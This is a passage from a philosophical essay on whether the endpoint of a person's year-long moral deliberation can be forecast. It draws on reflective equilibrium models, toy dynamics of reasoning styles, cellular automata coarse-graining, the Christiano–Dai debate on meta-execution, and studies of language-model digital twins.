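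We could rewrite M to include a rule for its own revision. Under the new version, a person follows the old rules until they see lightning and N's rules afterwards, so the two methods no longer conflict about what to do after lightning. A person can therefore change how they reason, even drastically, if their method already provides for the change. In the terms used earlier, their style is part of the state *s*ₜ, and the updating rule *U* stays the same.

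This reply can seem too easy, because we could also write a rule under which Judith becomes reckless after a blow to the head, and nobody would say that the blow gave her a reason to. The difference is probably whether she would have accepted the rule beforehand. Before anyone reworded a question, Judith would have agreed that people whose answers flip should trust their intuitions less, but not that people should become reckless after a head injury. A forecaster could test this by asking her in advance which discoveries should change how she thinks, though nobody can foresee every discovery.

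Elga's own example is about disagreement. On a *conciliatory* view, people should always move at least a little towards the opinion of a friend whose judgment they respect. Suppose Judith holds this view and her brother, whose judgment she respects, rejects it. Her view requires her to move towards his, and so to give up some of her own. Even if she only became unsure which of them is right, she would respond differently to the next disagreement, and so would already be using a different method.

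Elga concludes that people can be conciliatory about almost everything, but not about how to handle disagreement. He argues that every fundamental method needs the same exemption, so this isn't special pleading. For example, a magazine that recommends one toaster can't consistently tell readers to trust a magazine that recommends a different one. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, finds that many views about disagreement are vulnerable to this difficulty to some extent, not only the view that people should always compromise.

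Elga's argument is sound for a person with one complete method that covers every possible experience. Real people probably don't have one. Judith had a rule about trusting strong feelings and a standard for jurors, but no rule for what to do when the two conflicted. Because they did conflict, she couldn't be coherent without changing something. Elga shows that a coherent method can't recommend a rival, but someone with incoherent rules can still have good reasons to repair them, though the argument doesn't show which rule to repair.

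### Checking a method without neutral ground

A skeptic could say that Judith's repairs prove nothing. She checked her feelings against her standard for jurors, but the skeptic can ask what she checked that standard against, and can ask the same about any other standard she names. She must stop at something she hasn't checked, go on forever, or return to something she has already used. Carlsmith has a closely related worry about idealized procedures that would each endorse themselves.

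The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this objection to reflective equilibrium. He argued that making beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to start with, since fiction can be coherent too. He wanted people to choose moral principles by exposing their desires to facts and logic alone, without relying on moral intuitions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, the upbringing and society that may have distorted people's moral judgments also shaped their desires, so Brandt's starting point is no more neutral than the one he rejects.

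Judith doesn't need a neutral starting point if she only wants to improve on what she has. She can check one of her views while relying on most of the others, and later check some of those. Accountants do something similar when they compare the ledger with the bank statement. Either could be wrong, but the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both by chance.

This works only if the checks are at least partly independent. Daniels similarly requires background theories to draw some of their support from judgments other than those that support the principle. Otherwise a person counts the same judgment twice. Likewise, when a method passes a check, that means little if an unreliable method would probably pass it too, as with Judith's reworded questions. Crystal gazing can't be used to check itself because a worthless ball could show "Yes" as easily as a good one.

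Partial revision still can't help Judith find a mistake that affects everything she would use to look for it. Critics of reflective equilibrium point out that someone firmly convinced that random killing is a duty might reach equilibrium with that conviction intact. So the reply shows that people can have good reasons to change how they reason, but not that people with different starting points will make the same changes.

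Joseph Raz and other critics also complain that wide reflective equilibrium is hardly a method, because its supporters can absorb any criticism of it. Thomas Scanlon largely agrees, but denies that this is a serious problem, since people using the method still can't declare some class of judgments justified, or worthless, before they begin. The complaint is more troubling for a forecaster, because knowing that Judith is seeking reflective equilibrium rules out very little about where she will end up.

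### Shared reasons and personal weights

Some reasons for changing how one reasons should persuade nearly anyone. Judith's brother had to change something once he saw that his roulette bets contradicted his other beliefs, and people who care about the truth have reason to rely less on a feeling that reverses when the wording changes. These reasons mostly show what is wrong with a way of reasoning. The choice of a replacement depends more on people's priorities.

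A made-up calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose Judith has firm verdicts about 10 cases involving animals. She could keep a patchwork of separate rules for kittens, fish and so on, which matches all 10 verdicts. Or she could adopt the simple principle that equal suffering matters equally, which matches 6 of them. Give the patchwork 10 points for fit and 2 for simplicity, and the simple principle 6 for fit and 9 for simplicity. If *w* is the weight she gives to fit, then

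score = *w* × fit + (1 − *w*) × simplicity

Formal models of reflective equilibrium use scores of roughly this kind. The two options tie when *w* is about 0.64. A person with a weight of 0.6 chooses the simple principle, but Judith, whose weight is 0.7, keeps the patchwork.

Now Judith discovers that her feelings depend on whether an animal cries out. This discredits three of the four verdicts that conflict with the simple principle, so she drops them. The principle now matches 6 of the remaining 7 verdicts, which raises its fit to about 8.6 points, and it now ties with the patchwork at a weight of about 0.83. Judith therefore switches to the simple principle. Two other people accept the same reason without changing their minds, because the one with a weight of 0.6 had already chosen the simple principle and the one with a weight of 0.9 still favors the patchwork.

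In this example, the forecaster only needs to know whether Judith's weight is below 0.64, above 0.83 or in between, and a few questions at the start might be enough to find out. The forecaster could then treat the weight as a fixed input and base the rest of the forecast on shared reasons.

But people can also revise their weights. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) describe how scientists might decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Scientists have to trade off virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power, usually without a formula. Duerr and Fischer think a scientist's way of weighing these virtues should match their judgments about other cases, typically ones they regard as clear examples. If Judith set her weight this way, it would depend on which cases she compared and on her verdicts about them, and those verdicts may have changed during the year.

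It would help the forecaster if good reasons eventually led everyone to the same weights, but philosophers who have long thought about this still disagree. Catherine Elgin gives a person's initial judgments a presumption in their favor, whereas Michael DePaul gives them no priority and allows for something like a moral conversion. Rawls acknowledged that the course of a person's reflection might affect which principles they settle on. He seems at first to have expected people to converge on his conception of justice, but he later gave up the idea that they would all reach the same wide equilibrium. He came to think that complex questions and different experiences lead reasonable people to different moral outlooks. This doesn't show that people would still disagree after a thousand years, but it makes convergence risky to assume.

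So a forecaster who barely knew Judith could probably predict that she will stop treating a fish's silence as a sign that its suffering doesn't matter. But the simple principle might also require her to care about shrimp and insects. To predict whether she will accept that, the forecaster would need to know how many of her firm verdicts she is willing to give up for a simpler view, and whether a year of reading will change that.

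## When can the end of a deliberation be predicted without following every step?

A forecaster may not need to follow Judith through a whole year of reading, even if that reading will change how much she values a simple view. The balance of a savings account also changes every year, but people can calculate it decades ahead.

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight Judith gives to systematic argument rather than gut feeling. *w* is a fixed parameter of her updating rule unless reflection changes it, in which case it is part of her state and the rule must also describe how *w* changes. In both cases the forecaster has a fixed rule and a starting state, and predicting the end without following every step depends on whether that rule has a shortcut.

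### Three toy models

The rules below are invented illustrations, not estimates of how real people change.

Suppose first that each round of reflection moves *w* halfway to 0.6, perhaps because Judith keeps finding that this mix serves her best. After *n* rounds,

*w*ₙ = 0.6 + (*w*₀ − 0.6) / 2ⁿ

so she ends up at 0.6 wherever she started. Her style changes, but the forecaster doesn't even need to measure it.

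Suppose instead that each round increases *w* by *w*(1 − *w*)(2*w* − 1). Let *w* be the share of her decisions that Judith makes by argument. She would follow this rule if, for each new decision, she remembered three random decisions from the previous round and copied the method she used for most of them. The chance that she used argument for at least two of the three is 3*w*² − 2*w*³, which equals *w* plus the increase above. A small majority therefore grows into a large one. The table compares this tipping rule with the settling rule above.

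| Round | Settling, from 0.20 | Settling, from 0.90 | Tipping, from 0.45 | Tipping, from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Under the tipping rule, two people who start out almost alike can end up as opposites. Even so, the forecaster can predict where each will end up by checking whether *w* starts above or below 0.5.

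In the third model, the order in which Judith encounters an argument and a skeptical lesson affects her conclusion. Her initial degree of acceptance that eating fish is wrong is 0.2. The argument moves her acceptance a fraction *w* of the remaining way to 1, and a skeptical lesson, such as the history book about people with appalling moral convictions, raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.7. If the lesson comes first, the argument takes her to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the argument comes first, *w* is still 0.3, so the argument takes her only to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44.

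### When order matters

If Judith reassesses the argument at the end with her final style, starting again from 0.2, she reaches 0.76 in both cases. She has to set aside the effect of the first hearing, because if she simply heard the argument again, she would count it twice and reach 0.93 in one case and 0.83 in the other.

Reassessment doesn't help predict the outcome under the tipping rule, because the final styles differ. If Judith ends with *w* near 1, she reassesses the argument and accepts its conclusion almost completely. If she ends with *w* near 0, her acceptance stays at about 0.2. The timing of a single lesson can decide which happens. Suppose *w* starts at 0.45 and Judith reads a book that adds 0.1 to it. If she reads the book at the start or after one round, *w* rises above 0.5 and climbs towards 1. If she reads it after two rounds, *w* has already dropped to 0.39, so the book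 raises it only to 0.49 and it falls back towards 0.

Order can also matter when style never changes. Suppose *w* stays at 0.3 and an argument on the other side moves her acceptance the same fraction of the way to 0. If she hears the argument against eating fish and then the reply, she ends at 0.31. In the opposite order she ends at 0.40, because the second argument reduces the effect of the first. So a forecaster can't conclude from path dependence alone that the person's style has changed.

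Even when the number of possible orders is huge, the forecaster may have little work to do. Suppose Judith meets twenty items: the skeptical lesson and nineteen arguments against eating fish that all work as above. Swapping two of the arguments changes nothing, so only the position of the lesson matters, and there are 20 different results. All of them are above 0.999, because nineteen arguments on one side convince Judith whatever her style.

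Bramson (2008) reviews several rival definitions of path dependence in *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*. Under the political scientist Paul Pierson's definition, early events select among several possible equilibria. Bramson doubts Pierson's assumption that these events have to come from outside the system, but agrees that an outcome is path independent if it is the only one possible. By that test, the settling rule is path independent and the tipping rule isn't.

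Another kind of shortcut is the Markov model, which Bramson uses. It lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving between them. Suppose that each year an undecided reasoner has a 20% chance of becoming firmly systematic and a 10% chance of becoming firmly intuitive, and that people in either firm group never change again. Moves to the systematic group are twice as likely, so two thirds of undecided people end up there. The forecaster can calculate this for a thousand years of reflection without simulating anyone, though the result is only a probability for any particular person. It also depends on whether three states are enough. If people's chances also depended on what they had read, the forecaster would need many more states, and someone would have to estimate all the probabilities.

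### Combining steps

Some shortcuts work by combining many steps into one. For example, a person could start with 1, multiply by 3, divide by some large fixed number, keep only the remainder, and repeat these steps on each new remainder a million times. The remainders soon look random, but the last one can be found without producing all the others, because many multiplications by 3 can be combined into a single multiplication by a larger number.

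In fact 25 multiplications are enough. Multiplying by 3 twice is the same as multiplying by 9 once. Squaring 9 gives a number that does the work of four steps, squaring that gives one that does the work of eight, and 19 squarings cover 524,288 steps. A million is the sum of seven of these step counts, so six more multiplications finish the job. (At each stage we keep only the remainder, so the numbers never get too big.)

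A small change to the rule makes the method fail. Suppose each step squares the current remainder instead of tripling it, and the fixed number is the product of two huge secret primes. Nobody knows a much faster way to get the result of a million such steps than doing them one after another, so cryptographers have used this process to encrypt messages that take a set amount of computing to open. But anyone who knows the two primes can skip almost all of the work. So two processes can look equally random when only one has a known shortcut, and a forecaster may need to know a process's internal details to use a shortcut.

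Two rounds of Judith's settling rule combine as neatly as two triplings do, since going halfway to 0.6 twice is the same as going three quarters of the way once. The tipping rule doesn't combine this way, because its formula involves *w* to the third power after one round, the ninth after two, and the 59,049th after ten. Writing out the formula for later rounds soon becomes impractical, but the forecaster can still easily identify the end point. A deliberation could similarly be hard to predict at most moments along the way but easy to predict at the end.

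### Coarse forecasts of irreducible processes

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through all of them. He proposed that such processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are so hard to predict. If Judith's mind is computationally irreducible, the fourth premise of the argument for following every step looks secure.

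However, this concerns the *exact* state, and people usually want to know something much less detailed. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much difference that makes. They used Wolfram's simplest cellular automata, each a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 256 possible rules. Some rules quickly lead to a uniform row, and others produce patterns that look random forever.

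For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a way to group neighboring cells into blocks, throw away some of the information in each block, and still have an exact rule for how the blocks change. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. But suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is full, meaning all 1s. A block is full three steps later only if it and both its neighbors are full now. The forecaster can therefore predict, without working out the pattern around it, that a run of 100 full blocks will lose one block at each end every three steps and disappear after 150 steps.

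Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rule 110 also has a predictable but nearly useless coarse description, which tracks only whether a block contains the sequence 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so a forecaster can correctly predict that it will vanish at once and never return. The other coarse descriptions they found for rule 110 left out very little detail, so they saved little computation. They found no coarse description for 16 rules, and couldn't tell whether none exists or they had run out of computing power before finding one.

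Rule 110 also raises the possibility that following every step isn't enough. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computation will ever finish. If a person's deliberation could be that complicated, a forecaster might follow it for a thousand years and still not know whether it would end. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* examines whether systems with unanswerable questions about their future can have coarse descriptions that are free of such questions.

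Another of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples better shows what Judith's forecaster should hope for. They describe a system in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, and the digits follow a simple rule of their own. The system as a whole is irreducible, but anyone who only wants to know the digits can ignore the letters. Likewise, the forecaster wants to know whether Judith will eat fish, not which memories will come to her as she deliberates. If her stray thoughts rarely affect her verdict, the forecaster can mostly ignore them, even if they are irreducible. But the digits are independent of the letters because Israeli and Goldenfeld built the system that way, and Judith's verdict may not be independent of her stray thoughts. A memory of a fish gasping on her father's boat might be what makes her take an argument seriously.

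### Sensitivity and cost

People sometimes call a process unpredictable because a tiny difference at the start leads to a large one later, or because the calculation would take too long, and these two problems have different remedies.

The tipping rule has only the first problem. Suppose a questionnaire measures *w* with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the forecaster knows nothing else about Judith. If she scores 0.8, they can be more than 99% sure that she will end up relying on argument. If she scores 0.55, they can be only about 69% sure. To be more certain, they would need a more accurate questionnaire. Simulating every round wouldn't help, because the simulation would start from the same uncertain score.

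Each cell in Rule 110 is either 0 or 1, so a forecaster can copy the starting row without error but still has to work through every step.

A coarse description can help with both. According to *Prediction* (2010), each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office follows a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Even unlimited computing wouldn't make it possible to follow them all, because nobody could measure their starting positions well enough. Yet the pressure in the room is easy to predict, since it depends on averages that the collisions barely affect. *Prediction* notes that the hard part is finding the right level of description. Physicists have found good descriptions for gases, but psychologists may not have found one for moral deliberation, and their current broad questionnaires could easily leave out whatever decides Judith's verdict.

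The argument for following every step is weaker if Judith's deliberation is sensitive to details that nobody can measure. A full simulation may then show where someone very like her would end up, but she could still end up somewhere else.

### A model of reflective equilibrium

The toy models leave out most of what Judith does when she reflects, which is to adjust principles and verdicts to each other. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of that process. A person in the model has commitments, which are sentences she accepts or rejects, and a theory, which is a set of principles. She tries to get the highest score on

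score = *α*_A × account + *α*_S × systematicity + *α*_F × faithfulness

where the three *α*s are weights that add up to 1. With seven sentences in play, the parts of the score are as follows:

- Account is 1 − (*d*/7)², where *d* goes up by 1 for each commitment that her theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
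- Faithfulness is 1 − (*f*/7)², where *f* is the number of her original commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

She chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The weights stay fixed throughout, so they are parameters in the sense used above.

Beisbart and colleagues use abstract sentences in their examples, but one example fits Judith well if we give its sentences concrete content. She has five verdicts about animals and is considering two principles that can't both be true.

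| Judith's verdicts | "Only suffering counts" | "Killing animals is always wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a fish in a painfully small tank is wrong | Agrees | Leaves open |
| Killing a fish painlessly for food is fine | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Letting a catch suffocate is wrong | Agrees | Agrees |
| Putting down a healthy dog painlessly is wrong | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Shooting a deer is wrong | Leaves open | Agrees |

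Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Two theories then tie for the best score. Each combines one of the principles with the verdict it leaves open, which Judith adds as a second principle. The computer breaks ties at random, so suppose it picks the theory that combines the principle against killing with the verdict about the tank. Judith now accepts everything that follows from this theory, including that killing a fish painlessly is wrong.

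She then considers leaving the tank verdict out of her theory. This would raise systematicity from 48/49 to 1 and lower account from 1 to 48/49. Since systematicity has the larger weight, she leaves the verdict out. In the next step she drops it from her commitments too, and after that nothing changes. She ends up with one principle and no view about fish tanks. The larger weight on systematicity seems a poor reason to lose a sensible opinion. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that real people hold some commitments more firmly than others, and say the model could include this.

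If the tie had gone the other way, Judith would have ended up thinking that only suffering counts and that killing a fish painlessly is fine. So the same person with the same weights can reach opposite conclusions on the question she set out to answer. This is path dependence without any change in style. A forecaster who followed every step of one simulated deliberation wouldn't detect it, and would have to run the model several times or follow both branches.

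Beisbart and colleagues proved that every deliberation in the model ends. Each revision either raises the score or changes nothing, so the person can't return to a combination of commitments and theories she has left. Since there are only finitely many combinations, she must eventually stop revising.

### Looking for the best end point directly

In the model, Judith always tries to raise her score, so a forecaster could skip the steps and search for the combination with the highest score. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments, it ended at a highest-scoring combination 95% of the time. In 500 runs with random weights, it did so 88% of the time. In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) wrote a new version of the program and got 93% and 88%, respectively.

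Several combinations can share the highest score, and then the search alone can't show which of them the person will reach. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the model on a wide range of topics and weights in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They report in the chapter *General Ensemble Properties* that 58% of cases had more than one best combination.

The search also quickly requires more computation than following the steps as the number of sentences grows. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence. Seven sentences allow 2,187 sets of commitments, but a hundred sentences, which is realistic for a serious moral question, allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No computer can check them all, and neither could Judith, although the original model has her do so every time she revises her commitments. In two of Freivogel and Cacean's variants, she changes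 her view of at most one sentence at a time. With a hundred sentences, that leaves about 200 possible changes at each step, which a laptop could compare instantly.

These step-by-step variants are more realistic, but the shortcut works badly for them. In *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, another chapter of the report, only 33% to 54% of their deliberations ended at a best combination, compared with 73% to 76% for the variants that search widely. The share also fell as the number of sentences grew. A forecaster who knew Judith's rule might therefore do best to follow every step, because Judith will often get stuck before she reaches the best end point. Following every step could take less than a second in a model like this, though it would be a vast amount of work if each step were a moment in the life of a simulated brain.

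### How much the starting point matters

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel used the model to test whether people who start with different views end up agreeing. Freivogel counted only *full* equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly what the person accepts. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. So random ties don't matter in about three-quarters of these cases.

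Freivogel also compared pairs of people who started with different random views on the same topic. In 2,444 pairs, each person had only one possible full equilibrium, and 27% of these pairs had the same one. The two people's views were compatible in 7% of pairs at the start and 31% at the end, so most pairs still contradicted each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and also found that a community rarely converges on a small number of equilibria, even though each member is certain to reach one.

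Freivogel ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting views on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and there were only 22 different equilibria to reach. Because many starting views lead to the same equilibrium, a forecaster can get some details of Judith's present views wrong and still make the right prediction. However, people who start with different views may reach different equilibria, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection will bring people together.

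The weights strongly affect these results. With other fixed weights, the typical number of equilibria ranged from 16, when systematicity had the most weight, to 55, when it had the least. When Freivogel repeated one set of simulations in the thesis with the weights for account and faithfulness swapped, the share of best-scoring end points that were full equilibria fell from 75% to 5%. In the model, people who care more about keeping their original verdicts than about fitting them to a theory tend to adopt a simple theory and then ignore it. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the model's behavior depends too much on such details for anyone to say how well it performs in general.

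### Letting the weights change

None of these simulations lets the weights change during a deliberation, but there is a good case for allowing it. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that people arrive at the relative importance of goals such as simplicity and precision through reflection, and don't have to settle it beforehand. For example, someone might discover that she can use a few simple principles if she accepts a little less precision, and decide that her purpose allows it.

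Changing the weights can change the result even in Judith's small example. For the convergence study, Freivogel used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If the tie goes the same way as before, a person with these weights keeps the verdict about the tank, because she minds an unexplained verdict more than an extra principle. Suppose Judith starts with the original weights and drops the verdict, and then her weights change to Freivogel's. Under the model's rules, she doesn't take the verdict back, because her single principle already accounts for everything she accepts. She and the other person start with the same verdicts and end with the same weights, but they reach different conclusions.

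A forecaster would predict this correctly from her starting weights but not from her final ones. If the weights change in the opposite direction, she keeps the verdict at first and drops it later, so only the final weights give the right prediction. In both cases, the forecaster needs to know only the two sets of weights and roughly when she moved from one to the other, which is far less than everything she thought that year.

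Judith would end up slightly worse off by her own final standard if she started again with her final weights, as she did when she reassessed the argument from 0.2. Starting again would bring back the verdict about the tank, and by Freivogel's weights the conclusion with that verdict scores 0.991, while the conclusion without it scores 0.992. Her first route led to the higher score because it happened to take her past a point where she would otherwise have got stuck.

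Changing weights also undermine the proof that every deliberation ends, because the proof requires that the score never fall, and a change in the weights changes the score of every combination. Suppose that whenever Judith holds a patchwork of rules she comes to value simplicity more, and whenever she holds one simple principle she comes to value fit more. She could then switch between them forever. The forecaster could predict the cycle, but there would be no conclusion to report. If her weights eventually stop moving, as they nearly do under the settling rule, the proof applies from then on.

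Another of Beisbart and colleagues' proofs helps the forecaster more. If the model makes the same revisions in the same order with several different sets of weights, and no ties occur, it also does so with any mixture of those weights. Because the proof compares the options one step at a time, the result still holds if the weights change during the deliberation, as long as they stay among those mixtures. If the forecaster is confident that Judith's weights will stay inside some triangle of possibilities, they can run the model with the weights at each of its three corners. If all three runs are identical and free of ties, the forecaster knows her conclusion without knowing how her weights will move inside the triangle.

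To use this test, the forecaster needs some idea of Judith's weights. Beisbart and colleagues point out that an observer could estimate a person's weights from the changes she makes, so it might be enough to watch which verdicts Judith gives up for a simpler view. The forecaster also needs a limit on how far the weights can drift. The long-term studies of thinking styles offer little help with this because none of them measured how much added simplicity it would take for a person to give up a verdict.

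## How much of a person must a prediction reproduce?

A forecaster who can't work out how far Judith's weights will drift could build a model of her and observe how the model's weights drift. The model could range from a summary of her opinions to a simulation of her whole brain. A simple model is good enough if the things it leaves out don't affect her final weights, and people disagree about how likely that is.

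### Thinking in short sessions

Part of the disagreement concerns meta-execution, a scheme for building a long deliberation out of many short imitations of a person. Christiano defended his approach in a discussion below Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* (2017). His critic was probably Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI. The critic complained that people with objections to Christiano's approach hadn't written them down, and Dai made the same complaint elsewhere under his own name.

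Suppose a forecaster splits Judith's year into ten-minute sessions. In each one, a fresh imitation of Judith, as she was on the first day, reads the notes from earlier sessions, thinks for ten minutes and adds to them. The notes can hold facts about fish, arguments and her latest verdict. Dai objects that hearing an argument also changes a person's mind in ways they can't put into words, and that these changes are lost when each session ends. He thinks the sessions may therefore lead to a conclusion the person wouldn't have reached, especially if the aim is to match the natural course of her thinking. The problem is smaller for results that anyone can check. A proof written in ten-minute pieces is still a proof if every line is valid, but no one can check in the same way whether Judith would have given up fish.

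The settling and tipping rules give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the notes always miss the same share of how far Judith's style has moved from its starting point. Each new imitation then starts that much closer to her original *w*, the weight she gives to argument. The table shows where *w* ends up.

| Share of the change lost | Settling rule, from 0.20 | Tipping rule, from 0.55 |
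|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A tenth | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Losing a tenth does little harm under either rule. Losing half is serious, and a short test wouldn't reveal it. Under the tipping rule, the imitations are only about 0.01 behind the real Judith after the first round, a gap too small for any questionnaire to detect. She goes on to rely entirely on argument, while they stay at 0.60. Dai similarly says that short-term results may be a poor guide to the long-run safety of meta-execution.

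However, a change that Judith can't describe can still be simple. In this example, it is a rise in a single number, *w*. She may not know that *w* has risen, but someone who watched her decisions could estimate it and give the estimate to the next imitation. So Dai's objection is strong against a process that depends on what people can write down about themselves, but weaker against a model that also uses what others can observe about them.

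### Deliberators who rewrite their own rules

Dai describes two ways to become confident in a substitute for human deliberation. One could understand good reasoning well enough to define it and show that the substitute does it. Or one could define ideal reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude in safe and supportive surroundings, and show that the substitute reaches similar conclusions with about the same frequency.

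He has little hope for the second approach unless the substitute is a very close copy of the process, such as a group of highly accurate emulations of the people. Nobody can collect data on where long philosophical reflection ends. A substitute that did well on every question people could check might still go wrong on unusual ones.

Dai doubts that the forecaster's job would be easier if the group began by agreeing on rules for the rest of the deliberation, which the forecaster could then apply. He expects the group to spend a long time comparing possible rules, and to adopt rules that include ways of dropping or replacing them. The forecaster would then have to predict which rules people eventually settle on, if they settle at all.

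For example, Judith might resolve to hear both sides of every question before judging it. Months later she might decide that some positions aren't worth hearing, and later still that she was too quick to exclude them. Each resolution affects which arguments can persuade her to adopt the next. A forecaster who knew only her first resolution would know little about her last.

### Doing without the forecast

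Christiano replied that an AI acting on people's behalf has to be competent and help them stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it needn't share the values they would reach on reflection. On this view, a good assistant could fetch Judith's books and check her figures without knowing whether she will stop eating fish.

Dai answered that failing to work out a person's reflective values looks like a kind of incompetence, and that an AI with this failing would probably have others. That doesn't seem to follow, since an accountant can do excellent work for a client without knowing whether she will lose her faith. But keeping Judith in control does require some predictions. If the order of the arguments can decide what she concludes, an assistant that chooses her reading could steer her without meaning to. To avoid this, it would need to know which choices are likely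 to have large effects, even if it couldn't predict what she would conclude.

They also discussed how much outside influence a deliberation can tolerate. Christiano said he would happily trust his own future reasoning even though his future self will use a toaster designed by an ordinary engineer, or learn relativity from a textbook. He has no proof that such things leave his conclusions unchanged, and new memories normally change the result of a deliberation. Dai replied that people have long experience with toasters and textbooks, and that any effect probably disappears among the many chance influences on human thought. Given enough time, readers could also have worked out the textbook's contents themselves. Nobody has comparable experience with meta-execution, and Dai worried that a hostile superintelligent AI could exploit subtle mistakes that no human would have noticed.

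This suggests judging a forecast by how close it comes to the best possible one. If Judith lived through the year many times, with different small accidents each time, she might give up fish in seven years out of ten. The best possible forecast would then be a 70% chance, and a model that gives this figure needn't include details such as her toaster. Researchers who build models of real people use a similar standard when they compare a model's accuracy with how consistently the people themselves answer the same questions.

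### Predicting what people would say today

Researchers create a digital twin by giving a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, information about a real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, from 2026, twins based on both the interviews and the surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. When the participants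 answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their earlier answers. Twins that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex matched 60.4%, hardly more than the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer.

Park and colleagues ran a test that bears on Dai's objection. They had a language model reduce the interviews to bullet points, which removed people's own way of speaking but kept the facts. For twins without the survey answers, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. So nearly all of the useful information in an interview was in the things a person can put into words. But it was useful for predicting present answers, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the study didn't follow people over time.

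The twins were worse at predicting behavior. In five economic games with real money, the twins with the most information made larger errors than if they had predicted the average choice for everyone. Extra information about a person also did not make the twins less rational than people are. The twins seem to express a person's opinions but reason like the language model, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants to reproduce how that person reasons.

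*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, provides more evidence of this. It includes the need for cognition scale and a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so a twin has direct information about how much its human enjoys thinking and how often they fall for tempting wrong answers. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% when people answered again two weeks later and 59.2% for random guessing. But in a task about guessing random outcomes, every twin chose the best strategy, while only about 30% of the people did. In another task, participants saw a misleading number before estimating how many African countries are in the UN. The number swayed the people, but 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer.

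In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20, somewhat higher than the 0.145 for personas given only demographic information. On a measure of accuracy where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748 and the demographic personas scored 0.746.

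Park and colleagues' twins did much better than this. They used interviews as well as surveys, ran on a newer language model, and answered familiar kinds of questions, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar material. Unfamiliar questions are the more relevant test for Judith's forecaster, because a long deliberation would lead her to questions that nobody thought to ask at the start.

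All three studies compare a twin's answers with what the person says now or said within a few weeks. A twin could match those answers very well and still be useless for predicting change. If Judith says today that eating fish is fine, a perfect twin of her today will say so too, but that doesn't show whether the twin would respond to a year of arguments as she would.

### Predicting how people change their minds

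A few researchers have tested change, mostly with deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the organizers first survey a representative group of citizens. They then give the participants balanced reading material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and survey them again.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. The researchers created a persona for each participant from 13 demographic facts and asked it the same questions before and after showing it balanced briefings. The table shows the average change in hostility towards the other political party, on a scale from 0 to 10. A minus sign means less hostility.

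| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

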